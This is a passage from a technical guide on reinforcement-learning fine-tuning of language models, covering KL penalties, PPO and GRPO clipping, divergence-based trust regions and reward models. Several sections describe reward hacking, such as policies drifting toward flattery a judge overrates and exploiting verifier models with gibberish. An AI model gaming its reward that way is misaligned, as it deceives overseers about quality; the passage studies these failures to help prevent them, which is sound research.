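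Putting K1 in the reward can cause a problem under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that four responses all earn a reward of 1, β is 0.001, and their K1 totals are 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats. The penalised rewards run from 0.998 down to 0.995, and the division turns them into advantages from +1.34 to −1.34. The penalty alone then produces advantages as large as those that differences in task reward would produce, and making β ten times smaller would not change them. Shah and colleagues avoided this by using methods that do not divide by the standard deviation. Another option is to set a minimum for the standard deviation, and Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest a value such as 0.1.

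A small numerical test can catch most gradient errors in a few minutes. An engineer can set the reward to zero and β to 1, give one token a log-probability of −1 under the policy and −3 under the reference, and read the penalty's gradient with respect to the policy's log-probability. With fresh samples and no baseline or normalisation, the correct gradient is 2. K1 in the loss gives 1 whatever the reference's probability is, and K3 in the loss gives 0.86. The test should not use the start of a normal run, because the policy equals the reference there and the correct penalty is zero.

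## Limiting each update with clipping and trust regions

The samples used to compute each update become less reliable as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy that generated them. Even a correctly computed KL penalty does not directly measure this loss of reliability.

### Why samples go out of date

Suppose a judge scores two-paragraph letters, giving 1 to those with exactly one joke and 0 to the rest. The behaviour policy puts a joke in each paragraph 10 percent of the time, independently, so its average score is 0.18. Jokes look very valuable in its samples because letters with a joke in the first paragraph score 0.9 on average, while letters without one there score 0.1. The gap is this large because the second paragraph rarely has a joke.

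PPO and GRPO use importance ratios to estimate how much a new policy would gain. The ratio for a joke corrects for its new probability in that paragraph, but the estimate still assumes that the behaviour policy writes the other paragraph. It therefore adds up the two changes as if each happened alone:

| Chance of a joke in each paragraph | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.075 |
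| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.00 |

At 0.90, 81 percent of letters have two jokes, compared with only 1 percent of the samples.

Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response would make the estimate correct on average, but the product is extremely noisy for long text. If every token of a 500-token response is 2 percent more likely than before, the response gets a weight of about 20,000. For this reason, *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate ratio for each token, as PPO and GRPO do. This leaves some error, which is small only while the policy stays close to the behaviour policy.

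### The TRPO bound and the length of a response

In the example, the estimated gain grows in proportion to the change in probability, while the error grows with its square. A small enough step in a promising direction is therefore a real improvement. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes this argument general. Qi and colleagues state its bound as

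$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho\,A(s,a)\big]-\frac{2\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here s is a state, such as the text so far, and a is the next action or token. ρ is the importance ratio, A is the advantage, and ξ is the largest absolute value of the advantage. D_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. η is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step.

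The first term is the estimated gain, and the second allows for error. TRPO maximises the estimated gain while keeping the divergence below a limit. The trust region is the set of policies within that limit.

RL on language models usually doesn't discount rewards, so γ is 1 and the bound breaks down, because it divides by zero. Qi and colleagues prove two replacements for responses of at most T tokens:

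$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge L-2\xi T(T-1)D_{\max}^2,\qquad J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge L-4\xi\bar D$$

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]$$

J is now the average reward with no KL penalty, L is the estimated gain, R is the reward of a response, and ξ is the largest reward in absolute value. D̄ is the total variation summed over a response's tokens and averaged over responses. In the joke example, if we treat each paragraph as one token, the first bound allows an error of 4(p − 0.1)² when the new chance of a joke is p, which is twice the actual error.

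The factor T(T − 1) appears because an early change alters the context of every later token, and the number of pairs of earlier and later tokens grows with the square of the length. To keep the same allowance for a response ten times as long, D_max must be about one tenth as large. With rewards of at most 1, keeping the allowance below 0.1 requires a D_max of about 0.002 for 100 tokens, 0.0004 for 500 tokens and 0.00005 for 4,096 tokens.

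These limits are hundreds of times smaller than the ones that work in practice. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the error in the reward could be over 4,096 tokens when the KL at each position is at most 0.0001. The classical bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's tighter bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about total variation, and both are still larger than any possible improvement.

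The bound with D̄ does not solve this problem. If every token drifts equally, it is the tighter of the two only when its allowance exceeds 8ξ, which is four times the largest possible change in the average reward. It is more useful when a few tokens move a lot and the rest barely move. The theory gives good reason to limit total variation and to worry more about long responses, but the threshold has to come from experiments.

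### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's constrained optimisation needs second-order information about how the policy changes with its weights, which is too expensive for large models. PPO instead maximises a simpler objective, summed over tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, and a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. Between these limits, the two terms are equal and clipping has no effect. Outside them, the clipped term is constant, so it has no gradient. With ε = 0.2, the four possible cases are:

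| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |

Clipping is therefore one-sided. A token that has moved against its advantage keeps its gradient, which pulls it back.

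*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) explains why clipping does not enforce a strict trust region. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but a single large step can still pass it, and no gradient from that token then pulls it back. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can also keep changing a token's probability after PPO has clipped it.

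GRPO puts the same expression inside an average over the G responses in a group:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

This formula contains both constraints, since it ends with the KL penalty against the reference. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so the upper limit can clip only tokens in good responses and the lower limit only tokens in bad ones. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, a change called Clip-Higher.

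### What the ratio gets wrong

Qi and colleagues argue that a probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a language model has changed, because the vocabulary is huge and most of its tokens are rare. They compare two updates:

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Clips a further increase |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows a further decrease |

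The change to the common token moves 19 times as much probability, but only the change to the rare token triggers clipping. Total variation is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, so PPO in effect estimates total variation from a single token. For the rare token, that estimate would be 49.5, although total variation cannot exceed 1.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *BandPO* how PPO's clipping holds back rare tokens that score well. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before PPO clips it. A token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 because its ratio would be only 1.11, which is below the upper limit of 1.2.

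Qi and colleagues found that many of the tokens GRPO clipped most often in a maths training run were numbers, symbols, or words that organise an argument, such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since". In another experiment, they removed both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1, which made training considerably faster and worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely improved the speed. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but the reward later dropped as entropy collapsed.

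Unusual words in prose are also rare tokens, so ratio clipping probably slows the rise in their probability. That is a disadvantage if the word is a fresh image in a story, but it may be useful if the judge overrates a strange phrase. If a token's probability grows by 20 percent per batch, it takes 42 batches to rise from 0.0001 to 0.2. A limit of 0.2 on the amount of probability moved would allow the same rise in one batch. The learning rate would normally prevent such a large update, but a looser limit on rare tokens gives the team less time to notice a new exploit.

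### A mask based on divergence

The method that Qi and colleagues propose, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the ratio test with a test of divergence. It multiplies each token's term ρ_t A_t by a mask:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\0&\text{if } A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

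D_t is the divergence between the behaviour policy and the current policy at that position. Computing it over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats the choice as binary, between the sampled token and everything else. Total variation is then just the absolute change in the sampled token's probability:

$$D_t=|\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)-\pi(y_t)|$$

This estimate never exceeds the true divergence, but it can miss shifts in probability among the other tokens. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

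With δ = 0.15, the mask allows the change from 0.0001 to 0.01 but blocks any further decrease after the change from 0.99 to 0.80. Qi and colleagues used δ = 0.2 in most of their larger runs, which puts the change from 0.99 to 0.80 just inside the limit.

### When the sampler and trainer disagree

A trust region has to be centred on the policy that generated the samples, and the training-inference mismatch makes this difficult. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences between the sampling and training software in attention code, numerical precision and how operations are combined. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can send a token through different subnetworks and greatly change its probability.

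Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001, but the trainer gives it 0.9 because of such a switch. The ratio is 900. If the response has a negative advantage, PPO does not clip the token, because its ratio is above 1. The token then gets 900 times its normal weight because of a numerical accident. (Li, Liu and colleagues use this example but print the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

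DPPO's mask would also allow this update, because it blocks only updates that move the policy further from the behaviour policy. Capping the ratio is one remedy. Qi and colleagues used a cap of 5 in their larger runs, but a cap of 3 made training less stable in the smaller test below.

### What collapsed in the stability test

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset that the model could already solve. Hu and colleagues, who reused the problems, put the initial success rates at 20 to 80 percent. A stable method should eventually solve all of them, so a collapse would suggest that the method was at fault rather than the difficulty of the problems.

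Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each, and the trainer took four gradient steps on it. The researchers chose a low-precision number format, BFloat16, to expose numerical problems. They compared these methods, among others:

| Method | Limit on each update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratios alone | None | Mismatch grew, then training collapsed |
| CISPO | None, but caps ratios at 3 | Collapsed earlier |
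| MiniRL | Ratio clipping around recomputed probabilities | Mismatch grew, then training collapsed |
| MiniRL with capped ratios | The same, but caps ratios at 3 | Collapsed earlier |
| DPPO | Divergence mask around the sampler's probabilities | Stable, with nearly perfect reward |

They conclude that a trust region is essential even at very small learning rates. Later results support a weaker claim. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, also trained with importance ratios alone. Performance dropped in three of their six settings, in one case from 25 to 17 percent accuracy, but in some settings the unconstrained runs did very well. Hu and colleagues trained on the same 1,460 problems with one update per batch, and their run without a trust region had not collapsed after almost 6,000 updates. It scored 30.6 percent on competition maths, compared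 with 33.7 percent with their trust region. Some setups therefore work without a limit, but a team cannot easily tell in advance whether its own will.

#### Which probabilities to measure from

MiniRL collapsed despite having a trust region. After sampling, its trainer recomputes the probability of every token with the same weights and measures later changes from those recomputed values, as many open-source implementations do. The ratios therefore start at exactly 1, even when the trainer's probabilities differ from the sampler's.

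For example, suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.60, the trainer recomputed it as 0.50, and an update then lowered it to 0.42. The ratio of the new probability to the recomputed one is 0.84, which is within PPO's limits, but its ratio to the sampler's probability is 0.70, which PPO would clip.

Qi and colleagues changed only this starting point in a stable DPPO run. The mismatch grew and the run collapsed, which is good evidence that the starting point matters. Storing the sampler's probabilities also avoids the extra pass over the data, which they estimate saves about 25 percent of the training compute.

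#### The updates that caused the collapse

To find out which updates caused the instability, Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest mask that would stabilise the run that used only importance ratios. It was enough to drop a token's gradient only when the advantage was negative and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilise the run, and a threshold of 0.5 measured from recomputed probabilities also failed.

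At most 0.5 percent of updates met the condition for masking, and the reward became more erratic as their share rose. Blocking these updates prevented the collapse, so they were probably a cause of it, not just a symptom. The researchers tested only one small model on maths, in a setup they had designed to be fragile.

Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers likely can corrupt what the model knows. Another way to see the danger is to ask where the probability goes. If a token falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its alternatives become seven times as likely overall, although no sample has shown that any of them is good. GRPO makes such updates easy to trigger, because even words that were almost certain and perfectly correct get a negative advantage if the response scored below average. (Papoudakis and colleagues also treat positive and negative samples differently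 in app control, which a later section covers.)

Qi and colleagues also tested the full DPPO mask at a larger scale, training Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems in five setups. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and reached better final results in all five. GRPO collapsed in one setup and CISPO in another. DPPO's results changed little for total variation limits between 0.10 and 0.20, so the exact threshold seems to matter less than choosing the right quantity to limit.

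### Other ways to limit an update

Several other methods keep the idea of a trust region but change what they measure, or what they do when the policy leaves it.

BandPO keeps PPO's clipping but calculates separate ratio limits for each token from a single divergence limit. For total variation, the limits are 1 ± δ/p, where p is the token's probability under the behaviour policy. This is the same boundary as in DPPO's binary version. BandPO's experiments mostly used a KL limit of 0.05. At that limit, a token with probability 0.08 can rise to about 0.19, compared with 0.096 under PPO, and a token with probability 0.8 can rise to about 0.90, compared with 0.96 under PPO.

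Qwen2.5-3B averaged 22.0 percent on three maths competitions when trained with BandPO, 20.5 percent with Clip-Higher and 17.6 percent with ordinary GRPO. Li, Wang and colleagues also report that final entropy was about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with GRPO, although the two methods clipped a similar share of tokens.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. If the new distribution at some position is too far from the old one in KL, TROLL finds the closest distribution that is within the limit:

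$$\pi_{\text{proj}}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\ln\pi_{\text{old}}+\ln\pi}{\eta+1}\right)$$

In this formula, η sets how strongly the new policy is pulled towards the old one, and TROLL calculates it separately for each position. If there are only two options and the probability of one falls from 0.99 to 0.80, an η of 1 would bring it back to 0.95. Gradients still flow through the projected distribution, so TROLL keeps the token's training signal, which PPO's clipping would discard. An extra loss term pulls the model itself towards the projection. To save memory, TROLL stores only the most likely tokens, usually five to ten per position.

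Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping under several ways of computing advantages. With GRPO, replacing clipping with TROLL raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 64.0 to 69.1 percent on held-out problems similar to its training data, but only from 54.1 to 55.1 percent on a broader set of maths tests. With one GRPO variant, TROLL did slightly worse than clipping on the broader set. The two methods constrained a similar number of tokens, so TROLL's gains do not simply come from restraining the policy more.

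Yao and colleagues also object to throwing gradients away. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), replaces DPPO's mask with a smooth weight:

$$w_t=1-\mathrm{sign}\big(A_t(\rho_t-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi(y_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)|}{\delta}$$

When an update would move a token's probability further from its value under the old policy, DRPO reduces the update's weight steadily as the distance grows. The weight reaches zero at the limit and becomes negative beyond it, so the gradient moves the probability back. Updates that move the probability closer get extra weight. DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method in all six settings. A version that applied the new weight only outside DPPO's limit did about as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from moving probabilities back after they pass the limit.

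Yao and colleagues give the threshold as 12.5, but with δ = 12.5 in the formula above, every weight would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and no gradient would ever reverse. The number may refer to a differently scaled parameter, so a team should check the code before using this value.

Li, Liu and colleagues think it is a mistake to limit updates token by token. Dropping one bad token's gradient does nothing about the later tokens, whose context still includes it. Trust Region Masking therefore drops the whole response if the KL at any position exceeds the limit, which means it drops a larger share of long responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the method would drop about 5 percent of 500-token responses and 34 percent of 4,096-token ones.

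FlashREINFORCE also drops whole responses, but it applies its limit to the average of DPPO's binary KL over the response, so a response is not more likely to be dropped just because it is long. Hu and colleagues compared this with dropping individual tokens, using a limit of 0.001 for both. The run that dropped tokens had collapsed by step 1,237, with its training reward down from 0.18 to 0.01 and its entropy up from 0.37 to 5.6. The run that dropped whole responses was still stable at step 2,160.

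That result is weak evidence against DPPO. The failed run dropped every token above the limit, including those whose gradients would have brought the policy back, and its limit was 50 times tighter than DPPO's usual KL limit. Averaging can also hide a large change in a single token. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.30 has a binary KL of about 1.1 nats, which adds only 0.001 to the average of a 1,000-token response. FlashREINFORCE could easily accept such a response, even though Qi and colleagues found that large decreases like this one caused the collapse in their experiments. FlashREINFORCE reduces this risk by taking only one update per batch.

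| Method | What it limits | What it does beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Token's probability ratio | Drops gradients that go further |
| BandPO | Ratio, with limits set by the token's probability | Drops gradients that go further |
| DPPO | Change in the token's probability, or its binary KL | Drops gradients that go further |
| DRPO | Change in the token's probability | Reverses gradients that go further |
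| TROLL | KL at each position | Projects the distribution back |
| Trust Region Masking | Largest KL at any position | Drops the response |
| FlashREINFORCE | Average binary KL over the response | Drops the response |

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from maths, code and tool use, where a program checks the result. DPPO has the most direct evidence for free text, and it is simple to add to a GRPO trainer that already records the sampler's probabilities.

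### Small steps and total drift

All of these limits are measured from a recent version of the policy, so the stock phrase in the first section could spread without any update leaving its trust region. Becker and colleagues make the same point about TROLL, which keeps the policy close to its previous version rather than to a fixed reference.

A second example shows the KL at each stage. Suppose a judge slightly overrates flattery, and the reference opens 1 percent of its responses with a compliment. Each batch raises the log-odds of that opening by 0.1. Treating the opening as a single choice, this is how the drift builds up:

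| Batches | Probability of flattery | KL from the previous policy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 6.9% | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| 46 | 50% | 0.0013 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 92% | 0.0004 | 3.9 |
| 92 | 99% | 0.00005 | 4.5 |

No batch changes the probability of flattery by more than 0.025, and every ratio stays between 0.90 and 1.11, so PPO's clipping at 0.2 and DPPO's mask at 0.15 would allow every update. But by the last batch, the policy's KL from the reference is thousands of times larger than the KL of any single batch. Steps half as large would produce the same result after 184 batches.

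Enforcing the trust region perfectly would not correct errors in the reward. The TRPO bound guarantees an improvement in the reward used for training, which here is the proxy reward. If the judge that assigns this reward overrates flattery, the guaranteed improvement can come from more flattery.

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO on open-ended text. With Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, they trained Gemma-2-9B-It on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF. In both cases DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level.

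They also trained the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback and evaluated it with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model. The benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for response length. These are the results after 150 steps:

| Model | Training reward | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | Not reported | 69.4% | 59.4% | 3,147 |
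| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% | 2,003 |

DPPO had the better score on both win rates, and not because its answers were longer than the original model's. The divergence mask sped up optimisation without making the reward model more accurate. By step 450, DPPO's training reward had risen from 51.3 to 70.3, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, so they report the scores from step 150.

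The checkpoint was selected partly using AlpacaEval, which probably inflates the reported scores a little. The comparison also matches the two methods by training step, not by distance from the starting model, so it does not show which method improves quality more for the same amount of drift. The paper does not specify whether these runs also included a KL penalty.

In one of the reward-model runs, the total probability of tokens outside the 20 most likely fell from 0.6 to 0.1 percent within 100 steps. Qi and colleagues cite this as evidence that their 20-token approximation is accurate. It also means that the policy was becoming less varied even though the mask limited every update.

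A team that relies on a trust region alone should therefore still save the starting model and measure the KL from it every few hundred steps, even if the KL is not part of the loss. BandPO already has this model in memory because its objective includes a penalty against the reference. FlashREINFORCE never loads a reference during training, so a team using it on text graded by a judge would have to add this measurement.

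## Whether to keep, drop or replace the KL penalty

A trust region does not limit total drift, so a team still has to decide whether to penalise distance from the reference policy. By the end of 2025, developers of open reasoning models commonly left the penalty out. Their best argument was that a program checks the answers, and this does not apply when a judge grades the text. For judged text, most of the evidence favours restraining the policy in some way, but a KL penalty may not be the best way to do it.

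### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), the GRPO variant that introduced Clip-Higher, has no KL penalty. Its developers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University considered the penalty unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. That is a weak argument, since a policy that drifts a long way might need the penalty more. Their choice of reward is a better reason to drop it. They avoided reward models because policies hack them, and gave each response +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Their changes raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30 to 50 points, but they did not measure how much removing the penalty contributed.

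*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty can be dropped when a rule scores the responses instead of a reward model. A reward model learns from responses that the reference policy wrote, so the penalty keeps the policy on text where the reward model is accurate. A rule that compares final answers works equally well on unfamiliar text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. All the paper's experiments set β, the penalty's coefficient, to 0, so they did not test the argument.

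*GLM-4.5* (2025), from Z.ai, leaves the penalty out of its reasoning stage and gives no reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, cites all three works as evidence that this is common practice. It adds that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates and does not lead to over-optimisation or instability. This is useful experience from a large project, but the practice seems to have spread mainly by citation, since none of the three earlier works isolates the penalty's effect.

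Limited hardware is sometimes the reason for dropping the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and maths problems, dropped it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs.

Controlled comparisons support dropping the KL penalty when a rule checks the answer. In the maths runs of Liu, Liu and colleagues, training without a penalty scored about 10 points higher than training with one, though the coefficient was a heavy 0.5. Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.05 lowered a small model's score by 8 points.

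A KL penalty can lower accuracy because becoming more accurate increases the policy's KL from the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and is wrong otherwise. A policy that is always right and uses the two methods in the same ratio, 75 percent to 25 percent, has a KL of 0.92 nats from the reference, all of it due to eliminating wrong answers.

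*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty, CoKL, that avoids this charge. It compares the two models only on responses that a verifier accepts:

$$\mathrm{CoKL}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid \text{correct})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \text{correct})\big)$$

The always-correct policy in the example has a CoKL of zero. If it used method A 99 percent of the time, its CoKL would be 0.60 nats. The penalty therefore preserves the variety of correct solutions without limiting accuracy. But CoKL relies on the verifier, so if a judge accepts a hacked response that the reference sometimes produces, the penalty will help to preserve it.

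### What the 2026 model reports do

Developers have since moved further from the penalty when training agents, which use tools over many turns. In his course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that GLM-5's training omits the penalty to speed up improvement. He also reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, were trained without a KL penalty or a reference policy.

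Lambert and his colleagues tested a small KL penalty in TMax, their recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient, β, to 0 in the final recipe. Training was stable when the agent took fewer than 5 turns and became less stable when it took more than 10. Lambert attributes the instability to long interactions, samples from older policies and the training-inference mismatch, which all make drift from the sampler more urgent than drift from the initial model. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore mask gradients when the trainer's probabilities move too far from the sampler's, as DPPO does.

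Lambert also suggests that dropping the penalty may do less harm than expected. He cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that RL on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the original model, even without an explicit penalty. They also found that how much a model forgot other skills closely tracked how far it had drifted in KL, measured on the new task. This is reassuring about skills the training does not target, but less so about reward hacking, because behaviour can change a lot even when the KL is small.

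DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception among recent models, since it kept the corrected KL penalty described earlier, including for tasks that a model graded.

### Penalties against a moving reference

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for very long RL runs on reasoning tasks, kept the KL penalty but reset its reference to the current policy whenever the reward stopped improving, which returned the KL to zero. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ProRL's developers did this because the KL term could dominate the loss and slow learning as the policy moved away from a fixed reference.

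Researchers disagree about whether Kimi K2 has a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept one for stability, whereas Lambert says it has none. The objective that Huang and colleagues give for Kimi K1.5 and K2 explains the confusion. For each response, training minimises

$$\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\Big)^2$$

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. Differentiating this shows that training pushes up the response's log-probability in proportion to

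$$r(y)-\bar r-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The penalty in Kimi's objective has the same form as a K1 penalty in the reward, but it measures drift from the model that generated the samples. The objective therefore has a soft trust region but no limit on total drift.

Huang and colleagues show that resets can help even when the reward is perfect. They study coverage, which is how readily a model produces the best response to a prompt. For example, a policy might write the best response (reward 1) 17 percent of the time, a good one (reward 0.9) 70 percent of the time, and a useless one the rest of the time. One exact gradient step at a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward from 0.80 to 0.82 but slightly lowers the best response's probability, to 16.9 percent. Most of the gain comes from moving probability to the good response, which was already common.

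In this example the fall is tiny, but Huang and colleagues construct a case where the best response almost disappears, even though the starting model writes it at least one time in six. Average reward rises throughout, while the gradient that would bring the best response back almost vanishes. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward then grows exponentially with 1/√ε. No fixed KL penalty prevents this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to stop the collapse in time.

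With resets, the penalty can be strong, because each stage only has to improve a little on the last. If every stage reached its own optimum, the gap to the best possible reward after t stages would be at most β ln C / t, where C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. For a C of 6 and a β of 0.5, ten stages reduce this bound to 0.09. In the simplified models the theory covers, versions of PPO, GRPO and the Kimi objective with resets provably avoid the exponential slowdown.

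However, repeatedly resetting the reference policy is risky when the reward has errors, because it eventually removes the limit on total drift that the penalty was meant to impose. Each reset multiplies the policy by another factor of e^(r/β), so k stages at coefficient β have the same optimum as one stage at β/k. In the earlier three-response example, five stages at β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the hacked response from 8 percent after the first stage to 88 percent after the last.

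### Whether the reasons hold for judged text

The argument of Liu, Chen and colleagues requires a score that stays accurate on any text, and a model that grades responses does not provide one, even when the correct answer is known. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares maths training that uses a rule-based verifier with training that uses models to check answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored responses to 1,000 training prompts as a more trusted check.

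One checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specially for verification, did well on existing responses. But after about 450 iterations of policy training, the rewards it gave rose well above GPT-4o's, the policy's accuracy dropped and training eventually collapsed. Most of the successful exploits were single symbols or gibberish. Neither the rule-based verifier nor the same small model without the special training had this problem. A team should therefore not count a task with known answers as RLVR if a model decides whether the response matches them.

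Practice varies for text scored by a judge. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), which trains models for languages with little data, keeps KL regularisation because a large policy can find shortcuts in a reward model very quickly. *TEMPO* (2026), which trains models to make predictions without using later information, keeps a KL coefficient of 0.05 after early experiments showed mode collapse. It exempts fixed parts of the output, such as field names, so that the penalty applies only to text that can vary.

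Other teams use model-based rewards with no KL penalty. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for example, uses GRPO and an LLM judge to train a model to check mathematical proofs. The judge's score runs from 0 for a wrong verdict to 1 for an exact match, so the task is much narrower than judging an essay. For instruction following, GLM-4.5's developers combined rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques. They saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps and credit this combination, but they do not say whether the run had a KL penalty.

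The memory saving is the same whatever the reward, so it is still a fair reason to look for a replacement. But the finding that removing the penalty causes no over-optimisation depends on the reward, so it can't be assumed to hold for other rewards.

### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering the policy towards responses where the proxy reward is accurate, even if that takes it far from the starting model, instead of using a KL penalty to keep it close.

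They argue that hacks are often sharp peaks in the reward. Suppose two solutions to a maths problem contain the same reasoning, but one has some odd brackets and the judge scores it far higher. The difference in real quality is tiny, so most of the difference in score must be an error. The argument then has three steps:

1. Penalising the size of the gradient favours flat optima, where small changes to the model's weights barely change the average reward.
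2. At a flat optimum, small changes to the responses also barely change the reward.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a proxy reward with fewer sudden jumps has fewer errors of this kind.

The last step has an exact form:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

P is the probability that two of the policy's responses are within distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards that differ by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which true quality can change with distance, K must be larger than Lδ, and σ is the logistic function. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy is than the true reward at predicting which response people prefer.

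If K is 3 and Lδ is 0.5, the proxy assigns a probability of at least 95 percent to a preference whose true probability is at most 62 percent. If such pairs make up a tenth of all pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.022 nats. The guaranteed error in this example is small compared with the loss from random guessing, which is 0.69 nats.

The second step assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy chooses them from a normal distribution, but text is discrete and has no agreed measure of distance. The third step can fail for maths, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The argument also covers only sharp errors. If a judge overrates flattery however the policy words it, flattery forms a broad, flat region of high reward, and the method might favour it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the general risk of flat but incorrect optima, though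 they did not observe any in their experiments.

#### How to compute it

Gradient regularisation adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared size of the gradient. Differentiating this term directly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with two ordinary gradients:

$$g_1=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),\qquad g_2=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\varepsilon g_1),\qquad g=g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2-g_1)$$

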